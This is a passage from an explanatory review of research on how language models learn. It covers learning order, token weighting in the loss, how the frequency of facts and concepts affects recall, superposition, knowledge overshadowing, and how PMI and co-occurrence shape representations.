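The formulas suggest an order of learning. While *tη* is small, the output grid grows in proportion to *tη*, the grid *V* in proportion to (*tη*)², and the attention grid *W* in proportion to (*tη*)⁴. The model should therefore learn simple facts about which word follows which before it makes much use of distant words. It should learn how often single words occur even earlier, because almost every context raises the score of a common token like "the", while only a few raise the score of "justice".

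In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) found that models' predictions first come to resemble single-word frequencies, then the frequencies of pairs, then those of three, four and five words. As the match with longer patterns improved, the match with shorter ones declined, especially in large models. They studied 1,418 saved versions of models from different points in training, comparing the probabilities each version gave to words in ordinary English sentences with probabilities based on counts of word sequences. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters and used three different designs, two of them without attention. This work extends *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, by Chang, Tu and Bergen, which followed five training runs and found that models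 generate short, repetitive phrases before longer coherent text.

Simple statistics account for much of what language models predict. Michaelov and colleagues could explain between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation in predictions using only a word's frequency, the frequency of the five-word sequence it completes, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. That was at the point in training when single-word frequency mattered most. The figure then fell, but it stayed above half even in the largest models. Those models began to do well on standard benchmarks during the same late period, which suggests that their useful abilities lie largely in the part of their predictions that these statistics don't explain. Even then, the models gave common words somewhat more probability than the five-word frequencies justified.

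A model can learn to predict a particular token abruptly even when its average loss falls smoothly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, over more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drop came at about the same time for the same token when the team repeated the training from a different random start. It came earlier for frequent tokens than for rare ones, and earlier for tokens that could be predicted from a few preceding words than for those that needed hundreds. The loss dropped first on general web text, then on mathematics, and last on code.

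The shrinking push explains why the loss levels off at the end, but not why it takes a while to start falling, when the push on the right score is large. A likely reason is that the model doesn't yet distinguish this context from others that need different continuations, so their pushes largely cancel. The team also found that giving more weight to texts whose tokens were about to be learned made the loss on unseen text fall 11 per cent faster.

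Models also tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Zhao and Thrampoulidis used a toy corpus of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is [a plant]". The distinction between plants and animals explained the most about which words could follow which contexts, followed by the distinction between mammals and other animals. Under simplifying assumptions, their theory predicts that the more of this pattern a distinction explains, the faster a model learns it. They call the leading distinctions "most important", but "important" here refers to how much of the pattern a distinction explains.

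Models also keep reorganising what they have learned. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared versions of a Pythia model after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Early in training, patterns in the activations responded to particular strings, such as the "ans" in "vans". Later patterns responded to whole groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this shift continued after the model's accuracy had levelled off. A broad concept such as justice depends on this kind of grouping.

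### A loss with no term for importance

None of these formulas contains a number for how much a word or an idea matters. One could add such a number, *w*ᵢ, to the loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ *w*ᵢ ln *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, point out that the standard loss is the special case in which every token weight *w*ᵢ is 1. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.386 whether that word is "innocent" in "the prisoner was innocent" or "grey" in "the cat was grey", even though the first error could matter far more to somebody.

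How much a token changes the parameters also depends on how wrong the prediction was, so tokens with equal multipliers can have unequal effects. A comma that the model gave a probability of 0.99 barely changes them, while a rare surname that it gave a low probability changes them much more, even if the person plays a trivial part in the story. Upsampling also acts like a multiplier. If developers include a document three times, its tokens count about as much as if each *w*ᵢ were 3.

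Li and colleagues tried adding explicit weights to the loss. Each token's weight is the number of times it occurs in its passage multiplied by a measure of how few other passages contain it. This is a rough stand-in for importance, meant to raise distinctive words such as "relativity" and lower words like "the". But by the published formula, with 128 passages in memory, a passage containing "the" twelve times and "justice" twice could give each "the" a weight of 12 and each "justice" about 10. A final rescaling preserves that ratio. The team used this loss to train five existing models further. On average, this shortened the longest string that a model copied word for word from the training text by 14 per cent. The reduction was 58 per cent in one small model when training could change all its parameters. Performance on other tasks held up. The experiment didn't test what the models treated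 as important in any wider sense.

Other researchers have added weights for different purposes, treating a token as important if it is useful for teaching a particular skill. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) notes that the ordinary loss doesn't account for how important each token is, and gives more weight to tokens that become harder to predict when a model can't attend to the whole text. *VCORE* (2025) criticizes equal weighting for treating every token of a worked solution as equally informative and reliable, including the mistaken ones.

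A concept can have a large effect on training if it helps to predict text. Suppose a model's activations encode that a passage is about an unjust conviction, and this raises the probability of each of twenty later tokens, such as "appeal" and "released", from 0.10 to 0.12. The total loss falls by 20 × ln 1.2, or about 3.6. Raising the probability of the word "justice" from 0.25 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only about 1.3. The popular account is right that connections matter, since a concept with many connections can improve many predictions. But encoding that a page is a recipe or a cookie notice can lower the loss in the same way.

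Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured this kind of pressure directly. They trained probes to find the directions along which two Pythia models represented 12 properties, mostly word frequencies, grammatical roles and broad categories of meaning. They then calculated how sensitive the loss was to changes in the activations along those directions, compared with random directions, and subtracted the result for probes trained on random labels. The pressure first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But this order depended on how they timed the pressure. When they instead used the moment at which half of the total pressure had accumulated, the pressure came first for only 4 properties in each model.

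The pressure on a property could also fade during training. For parts of speech, it peaked early and then fell, though the probe could still identify them just as well. For single-word frequency, it returned later in training. The measure shows where changing the activations would affect the loss, but the team warns against treating it as evidence that the model uses a concept.

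## How does the frequency of a fact or concept affect what is learned?

Training adjusts a prediction less as the prediction improves, so the thousandth mention of a fact should change a model much less than the first few. Researchers test this by counting how often facts occur in a corpus and then asking models about them. Recall improves with frequency, but it follows the logarithm of the count more closely than the count itself, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Model size matters even more, and some recent results complicate the pattern.

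### Early results, 2022 to 2024

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55 per cent when around 10,000 did.

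Questions about rare facts might be harder for other reasons, so the team also retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model after deleting the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion, but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model had mostly failed on them anyway. This is good evidence that having more relevant documents causes the better recall.

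Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store by training small models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. They measured this information in bits, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. Each person's birthday was one of 67,200 possible dates, which takes about 16 bits (log₂ 67,200). The models stored about 2 bits per parameter, or one birthday for every eight parameters, after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures.

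How well a model learns a fact depends on the rest of the corpus as well as on how often the fact appears. When seven out of every eight training tokens were junk, the models stored about a twentieth as much useful information from 100 exposures. Even 1,000 exposures with the junk didn't quite match 100 without it. Putting a marker similar to a website's name in front of every useful text reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold.

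### A curve for size and frequency

In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues combine model size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The broadest topics, such as energy and health, each had more than 8 million works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, while the narrowest, school dropout prevention in rural areas, had 32.

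The models produced 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated service, scored each one by comparing its title, authors, year, publication and identifier with research databases, and lowered the score if a detail contradicted the record. Another model scored each reference for relevance to the topic. Recall quality is the product of the two scores and ranges from 0 to 1. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four researchers evaluated it without using Smith's ratings. SourceVerify agreed with human reviewers 94.4 per cent of the time, and every disagreement involved a real paper that it had failed to confirm.

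The main analysis covers 16 "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. They range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fitted formula is

quality = *σ*(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The sigmoid function *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60 per cent of the variation across 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42 per cent, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points.

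The other 40 per cent includes large differences between models of the same size. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B averaged 0.05 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Training data and methods evidently matter a great deal.

In the middle of the curve, where quality is 0.5, the slope of *σ* is 1/4. Ten times more works on a topic should therefore add about 0.46/4, or 0.115, to the quality. Ten times more parameters should add about 1.48/4, or 0.37. The curve bends over such a large step, so the full formula gives slightly smaller gains in the middle and much smaller ones near the top:

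| Starting quality | With ten times more works on the topic | With ten times more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Doubling a model's parameters produces roughly the same gain as multiplying the number of works on a topic by ten. The factor of two comes from raising 10 to the power 0.46/1.48, which gives about 2.0.

The formula also gives the number of works a topic must have before a model of a given size reaches a quality of 0.5. A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 780 works, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 220,000. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 million, far more than any of the 24 topics has.

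These calculations use the OpenAlex count as an indirect measure of training text, because Smith and colleagues couldn't see the corpora. Ten times as many works on malaria don't repeat each existing fact ten times as often, because they also add many new facts. The study is also observational, and model size and training quality tend to rise together from one generation to the next, so their effects are hard to separate.

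Still, 37 of the 38 models tended to do better on topics with more works. Larger models were also able to recall less-cited papers. The median paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

At the bottom of the curve, models filled in a template instead of recalling papers. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B listed a first author called Smith for all 24 topics. Frequency affected these answers too, but by leading the model to produce a common surname where the prompt required a real researcher's.

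At the other end, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, still about twenty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Average scores can hide this gap between topics. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review of earlier work, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) similarly concluded that larger models had improved average performance while failures on rare knowledge persisted.

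Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found an even closer link with model size, using 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Across 93 open models, the logarithm of the parameter count explained 91 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The way Li selected questions inflates this figure somewhat, because Li dropped any question that a weaker reference model answered and a stronger one missed.

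Li also found that newer models recalled no more of these facts than older models of the same size, although reasoning at a given size had improved quickly. This makes sense for facts that nobody can work out. If an institution could have been founded in any of 500 years, the right year takes about 9 bits to store, and better reasoning doesn't reduce that. One of Li's test questions is about a hacking contest run by a student group at a Chinese university. In May 2024 GPT-4o invented names for the contest's challenges, but by April 2026 several models could list real ones from more than one year.

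### Why rare concepts might fail first

One possible explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than its activations have dimensions (the number of entries in each list of activations). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in very small networks.

If two concepts have perpendicular directions, a model can read one without picking up any of the other. A list of *n* numbers has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are almost perpendicular and overlap slightly. The standard name for this overlap is interference (*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, 2026).

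In one of Elhage and colleagues' examples, a network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes this kind of network as

*x* = *Wf*

*f*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*)

Here *f* holds the five features, *x* the two numbers and *f*′ the recovered features. The grid *W* contains one direction for each feature, and *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* can act as a threshold. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two with the highest importance, a number the researchers set by hand, and dropped the other three. The two it kept had perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

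In such a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or 0.31. Directions that aren't neighbours are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If one feature is present at strength 1, interference gives its two neighbours false readings of 0.31 and the remaining two −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a threshold can remove the 0.31. But the pentagon works only if features seldom occur together. If two features that aren't neighbours are both present at strength 1, each has a reading of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the absent feature between them has a reading of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62.

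Superposition alone doesn't explain why rare concepts would fail first. If anything, Elhage and colleagues' work makes rare features cheap to store, because they are seldom present to interfere with others. Smith and colleagues therefore add an assumption: the more often a concept occurs in training, the stronger its stored signal. A model recalls the concept if this signal is stronger than the interference, which they estimate at roughly

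1/√*N*

where *N* is the number of dimensions available for facts. With 1,000 dimensions, the interference is about 0.03. With 10,000, it is 0.01. A rare concept with a signal of 0.02 would then get lost in the smaller model but not in the larger one, while a common concept with a signal of 0.1 would be safe in both.

This would explain why larger models recall less-cited papers. But Smith and colleagues use this account to motivate their formula, not to derive it. They chose the S-shaped curve partly for convenience, and their data don't rule out other shapes. They cite measurements from four families of open models in which the overlap between directions shrinks as models get wider, as the account requires, but those measurements don't test whether frequency strengthens the signal. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their results from toy models would carry over to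 real networks.

### Facts that models learn and then lose

Smith and colleagues tested finished models, so their results show what a model can recall at the end of training but not how that recall developed. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and tested the largest on the same questions every 20,000 training steps. They labelled the people, places and things in each passage, even where the text called them only "he" or "the team", so that they could count the passages that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer.

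The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. A fact counted as forgotten if the model answered a question about it correctly at one test and wrongly at the next. Between tests, the model forgot 5.2 per cent of facts that had appeared in more than 1,000 passages. It learned 8 per cent of those that had appeared in ten or fewer. The extra forgetting is partly to be expected, since a model can only forget what it has learned. But a model can still forget a fact after seeing it in more than 1,000 passages.

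The model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 training steps, when each step changed the parameters least. It learned the most facts about countries in that period and the most facts about religion in the period before. Among facts with more than 1,000 mentions, the model did better on those whose passages more often named both the subject and the answer. The model may learn less from a pronoun than from a name, although the team hasn't yet tested this by changing the text.

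Frequency also made facts harder to override. Gottesman and colleagues gave the model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then asked it to complete the sentence again. It repeated the false answer less often when the original pair, in this case France and Paris, had frequently appeared together in the training text.

The evidence on size is less consistent for small models. Gottesman and colleagues found that larger models were better at recalling facts with at least 100 shared mentions, but hardly better with rarer ones. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite in eight models of 172 million to 432 million parameters, all trained on the same Wikipedia corpus. On facts that appeared at least 1,024 times, accuracy ranged from 79 to 89 per cent and had little to do with size. On rarer facts it ranged from 26 to 33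 per cent, and the larger version of each design did better. The tests may explain some of the disagreement, because Christoph and colleagues had the models rank a set of possible answers, which can detect weak knowledge, while Gottesman and colleagues required them to produce the answer.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied continued pretraining, in which developers train a finished model further to update its knowledge. They chose 100 people and places, half well covered in the original corpus and half not, and trained three models on 9,171 updated Wikipedia pages about them. After each pass through the pages, they asked each model ten questions about each person or place and counted the subject as learned if the model scored at least 60 per cent.

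The best predictor of whether a model learned an update about a person or place was how often that person or place had appeared in the original corpus. Models repeatedly learned and forgot updates about the frequent ones, and barely learned updates about the rare ones. Loss on the training text fell steadily throughout, so it did not show when recall got worse. In a run of 100 passes over a reduced set of pages, one small model's recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

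The 60 per cent cutoff makes the effect of frequency look larger than it does in the average scores. OLMo 7B, the older Ai2 model in the study, started at 49 per cent on frequent entities and 33 per cent on rare ones. At the best point in training, its average score had risen by 7 percentage points on the frequent entities and 9 on the rare ones. The frequent entities kept their lead, and because they had started closer to the cutoff, they needed a smaller gain to cross it.

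In another test, OLMo 7B received the correct page along with each question. Its scores rose to 64 per cent on frequent entities and 61 per cent on rare ones, which closed most of the original gap. Frequency mattered much less when the model could read the answer instead of recalling it.

### When frequent facts crowd out rare ones

The results so far treat each fact separately, but a more common fact may also interfere with a rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model associated the country so strongly with its leader that the word "singer" had too little effect on the answer. The paper calls this knowledge overshadowing and finds that it happens even when every statement in the training data is true.

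To measure it, they trained models on artificial sentences that shared most of their tokens but had different endings. Suppose 100 training sentences follow the pattern of "Happy New Year" for every one that follows the pattern of "Happy Groundhog Day". A model with the overshadowing problem will complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". Zhang and colleagues divided the rate of this error by the rate at which the model completed the popular pattern correctly, and found that the result, *R*, followed

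*R* = *α* log(*P*/*P*₀)

In this formula, *P* is the ratio of popular to rare sentences, and *α* and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the data. Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore increases the error rate by as much as raising it from 5:1 to 50:1. Errors also increased when the shared part of the sentence was longer relative to the distinctive word.

If developers add more text about a popular fact, for example by upsampling, a related rare fact could become harder to recall even if it appears as often as before.

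Zhang and colleagues also found that popular facts overshadowed rare ones more often in larger models, which seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recall rarer papers. But the tasks are quite different. A model listing ten references can choose the ones with the strongest signals, while a model completing "Happy Groundhog" has to respond to a phrase that shares most of its words with a more popular one. Larger models may therefore store more rare facts and still give the popular answer when the two are easily confused, though neither study tested that combination directly.

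Some of the lost information seems recoverable. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without the distinctive word in the prompt, then adjusted the output to give that word more influence. This improved accuracy on their overshadowing test by 27.9 per cent without further training.

### A case where name frequency predicted little

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) studied whether familiar names help models reason about a text they are given. They wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia introductions and made versions in which invented names, dates and numbers replaced the real ones. All nine models did worse on the invented versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. Yet on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, at most 3.2 per cent of a model's wrong answers matched the original, real-world answer, so the models rarely substituted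 a remembered fact.

If exposure during training causes the advantage, the advantage should be largest for texts with very common names. The team tested this on the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B by counting how often the names appear in its training data. The correlation between the average count and the loss of accuracy was *r* = −0.103, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.252 to 0.028. The correlation is small and negative, although this explanation predicts a positive one, and the interval is compatible with no relationship.

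This doesn't contradict the evidence on recall, because the prompt contained the relevant text. Tighidet and colleagues also deliberately chose famous topics, so the comparison was mostly between common names and very common ones. They acknowledge that exposure may still have effects that average name counts don't capture. But their result is evidence against the idea that a model handles a subject better in every respect the more often that subject appeared in its training data.

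### What frequency secures

Models therefore recall frequent facts more reliably, though frequency doesn't guarantee recall. It would equally help them recall a popular error. The benefit also levels off as frequency rises. A concept as common as justice probably lies near the flat top of Smith and colleagues' curve, at least for a large model, so ten times more text about it would add little.

None of these studies measured what a model values. One of Smith and colleagues' topics, for instance, was insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria. A model that lists ten real papers on them gets full marks, regardless of whether it would prioritize saving lives or saving money when the two conflict.

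## How do a concept's links to other concepts affect what is learned?

According to the popular account, a concept gains weight from its links to other concepts as well as from its frequency. Links and frequency are easy to confuse because a common word also appears near more other words. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words in similar contexts have similar meanings, and J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." A reader who had never seen "tribunal" could work out much of its meaning from sentences that also contain "judge", "appeal" and "ruling".

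### Pointwise mutual information

Suppose we divide a corpus into a million short windows of text. "Justice" occurs in 1,000 of them, "court" in 2,000, and both together in 200. If the words had nothing to do with each other, "court" would turn up in 0.2 per cent of the windows with "justice", which is 2. The words therefore meet 100 times more often than chance would predict. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of that ratio:

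PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [*P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*)*P*(*y*))]

The table applies the formula to four invented cases.

| Pair | Windows with both | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "justice" and "court" | 200 | 2 | 100 | 6.64 bits |
| "justice" and "the" | 600 | 600 | 1 | 0 bits |
| "justice" and "court", if every count of "justice" doubles | 400 | 4 | 100 | 6.64 bits |
| "habeas" and "corpus" | 10 | 0.0005 | 20,000 | 14.3 bits |

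"The" shares three times as many windows with "justice" as "court" does, but chance alone would produce exactly that many, because "the" occurs in 600,000 windows. Doubling every count involving "justice" leaves its PMI with "court" unchanged, so PMI separates connection from frequency. PMI also measures how much one word helps predict another. Finding "justice" in a window raises the probability of "court" from 0.2 per cent to 20 per cent.

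The textbook chapter *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* illustrates the same point with a table of real counts from Wikipedia. "Information" occurs near "data" 3,982 times, and "cherry" occurs near "pie" only 442 times. If we treat that table as the whole corpus, the PMI is 0.09 bits for "information" and "data" but 4.38 bits for "cherry" and "pie". The chapter also warns that PMI favours rare words. If two misspellings each occur once in a million windows, and both are in the same window, their PMI is 19.9 bits, three times the score of "justice" and "court".

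PMI measures the link between one pair of words, but there is no agreed measure of how connected a whole concept is. One could take its strongest link, count the words it appears with more often than chance, or add up the windows it shares with other words. In the example, "habeas" has the strongest link, "justice" probably has many more such words, and "the" shares the most windows. Two researchers using different measures could therefore rank the same concepts in opposite orders, and both be correct.

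### From counts to word vectors

The clearest link between PMI and learning comes from word2vec, a 2013 program that learns a fixed list of numbers, or vector, for each word, much like the starting lists in today's language models. Word2vec receives real pairs of neighbouring words from the corpus and *k* random pairs for each real one. It adjusts the vectors so that multiplying the two vectors in a pair entry by entry and adding up the results gives a number, *x*, that is high for real pairs and low for random ones.

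In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this process settles. Suppose "justice" and "court" form 200 real pairs, and chance would have produced 2. Random sampling then produces the pair about 2*k* times. The real pairs push *x* up with a total strength of 200*σ*(−*x*), and the random ones push it down with a strength of 2*kσ*(*x*), where *σ* is the sigmoid function from the recall curve. The pushes balance when

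*eˣ* = 200 / (2*k*), so *x* = ln 100 − ln *k*

The PMI in natural logarithms is ln 100, or about 4.6. With five random pairs for every real one, *x* settles at about 3.0. Although nobody programmed PMI into word2vec, its vectors encode PMI minus a constant.

This result is exact only if the vectors are long enough to fit every pair. In Levy and Goldberg's experiments, the vectors for 189,533 words had at most 1,000 numbers each, so they could not fit every pair exactly. An error on a frequent pair counts more in training than an error on a rare one. The links between words determine what the vectors should encode, and frequency affects how accurately they encode it.

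### Which links a model learns first

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, calculated the order in which such a program learns. They simplified the loss and adjusted how much different pairs count. The target for each pair then becomes

*M* = 2(*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1)

where *r* is the ratio of actual to expected meetings. "Justice" and "court" score 1.96, "justice" and "the" score 0, and a pair that never meets scores −2. "Habeas" and "corpus" score just under 2, so a rare pair can no longer dwarf all the others.

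The full table of these scores contains patterns that involve many words at once. For example, "judge", "appeal", "court" and "verdict" all tend to meet one another, so a single legal pattern could account for many entries. Mathematically, the patterns are eigenvectors of the table, and each has a strength *λ*. If a pattern starts with a small strength *s* in the vectors, the time the program takes to learn it is roughly

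*τ* = (1/*λ*) ln(*λ*/*s*)

With *s* = 0.001, the program learns a pattern of strength 10 in 0.92 units of time and one of strength 5 in 1.70. It therefore learns the patterns one after another, strongest first, until the vectors have no room for more.

In 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the strongest pattern grouped personal names such as "Jones" and "David". The second grouped words about government, and the third grouped words about location, such as "adjacent" and "north". War came tenth, and by the hundredth pattern the groups no longer made sense to a reader. People, government, location and war are common topics on Wikipedia, which has many biographies. First names had priority in learning because they have many links to each other, although few people would consider them among the most important concepts.

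The simplified program solved 65 per cent of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 68 per cent for word2vec. Vectors that approximated the plain PMI table solved only 8 per cent, because word pairs that rarely or never occur together have very large negative values, which take up most of the vectors' capacity. So even for word vectors, PMI needs some adjustment to describe what a program of limited size learns. The theory also requires very small starting values and uses the same vector for a word and its contexts.

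### Links that run through other words

Two concepts can be linked without ever appearing together. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied this with the months of the year. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the calendar. The team proved that vectors trained on such counts should arrange the months in a circle, with the strongest two coordinates of month *m* proportional to

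cos(30° × *m*) and sin(30° × *m*)

They found this circle in word vectors and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

They then set all the counts between different months to the level expected by chance, which removed any direct link between months from the table. With a vocabulary of 25,000 words and vectors of 1,000 numbers, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The order survives because other words vary with the season. For example, "ski" is more common near "December" than near "August", and "beach" is more common near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

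The circle survives because the table is so large that the deleted counts fill only 144 (12 × 12) of its 625 million cells. The seasonal pattern gets stronger as more words share it, so changing a fixed number of cells matters less. The team cites earlier work in which analogies such as "king" is to "queen" also survived the removal of every sentence that contained both words.

By the same reasoning, deleting every sentence that mentions both "justice" and "court" might move "justice" very little, because "judge" and "appeal" would still connect the two. But the deletion experiment covered only months in word vectors, and the theory deals with concepts that vary along a scale, such as time and place. It's unclear how well the theory applies to an abstract concept whose meaning people dispute.

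Heavy coverage can also distort a pattern. Vectors for historical years should form a smooth curve, but the vectors learned from Wikipedia have kinks around the First and Second World Wars, which many Wikipedia articles cover.

### Co-occurrence and facts in language models

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether co-occurrence also predicts how a full language model handles facts. They used 25 kinds of factual relation, such as countries and their capitals or people and their mothers, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They left one relation, between landmarks and continents, out of the analysis because the answer was Antarctica 74 per cent of the time.

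In "Miles Davis plays the", the subject is Miles Davis and the object is "trumpet". Let *s* be the activation at the subject's name in a middle layer, and *o* the last layer's activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many layers lie between them, but for some relations a simple formula gives a good approximation of the whole calculation:

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

This is a linear map, which multiplies *s* by a grid of numbers *W* and adds a fixed shift *b*. The same *W* and *b* should also map Cat Stevens to "guitar". To estimate them, the team measured how small changes in *s* changed *o*, and averaged the results over eight examples of each relation.

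A map could give the right answers by accident, so the team also tested it in reverse. They used an approximate inverse of *W* to calculate what change to the activation for Miles Davis should make the model answer "guitar". They made that change inside the model and checked whether it gave that answer. The share of edits that work is the map's causality score.

The team used two Ai2 models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, at eight points in training. They searched about 2 trillion training tokens and counted the training sequences that contained both the subject and the object of a fact. Across relations, the average count had a correlation of 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. How often two terms appear together therefore predicts a simple link between them better than how often either term appears.

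The maps also became reliable after a fairly predictable number of co-occurrences. The average causality score was above 0.9 once subjects and objects had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 4,000 for OLMo 1B, and 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. How early in training a model reached this threshold made little difference. Some relations had good maps after only 41 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of OLMo 7B's training. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish that.

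A model can also state facts correctly without a reliable linear map for the relation. After five examples, OLMo 7B correctly named the constellation for 84 per cent of the stars tested, but its causality score for this relation was only 44 per cent. The stars and constellations had occurred together only about 21 times on average. For less common facts like these, the model must be using some calculation that a single linear map doesn't capture.

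The team could also use measurements of the maps to estimate how often an object appeared in the training corpus. These estimates were within a factor of ten about 70 per cent of the time, even for relations the team hadn't used to fit the method. The model's probabilities and accuracy were of little help for estimating frequency. But individual estimates could be far off. GPT-J's data mentions Princess Diana 27,094 times, but the team estimated 5,826 mentions when the prompt was about Prince William and 131 when it was about Prince Harry.

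This is strong evidence that co-occurrence correlates with simple internal links, but it doesn't show that co-occurrence causes them. Merullo and colleagues did not retrain the models on altered data, because of the cost, and they make no causal claim. They also used raw counts instead of PMI. A raw count rises if either term becomes more common, even if their connection stays the same, so the correlation of 0.82 doesn't separate connection from frequency.

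Eight further relations are more relevant to concepts like justice. They cover common-sense knowledge, such as the colour of a fruit's skin or the kind of person who does a certain task. The correlation for these relations was only 0.42. One problem is that people seldom state this kind of knowledge as a pair of fixed terms. For example, a writer can explain what historians do without using the phrase "researching history".

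### Variety compared with repetition

A fact can also have more links when people express it in more ways. In an earlier study with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether repeating one text works as well as varying it. They described 100,000 people in six sentences each, giving a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They pretrained a model on all the biographies, trained it further on questions about half of the people, and then asked it about the other half.

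With one biography per person, the model could predict the first token of each detail in the original text more than 99 per cent of the time, but it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the second half. A larger model also failed, even after reading every biography 1,350 times. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent.

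Five differently worded versions with the sentences in the same order raised accuracy to 41 per cent, and five shuffled copies of the same sentences raised it to 70 per cent. A single shuffled copy gave 4.4 per cent, so shuffling helped only when the model saw several different orders.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the model's activations. With only one biography per person, a probe could rarely identify the person's employer until the token just before the biography named it. The model had apparently learned something like "the person born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta", which doesn't help when a question contains only the person's name. With five varied biographies per person, probes could identify all six details almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the name.

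Varying the text changes what the model links the fact to. If the employer always follows the university, the model can predict the employer from the university, but if the order changes, the person's name becomes the most reliable clue. In this experiment, the number of different contexts mattered much more than the number of repetitions.

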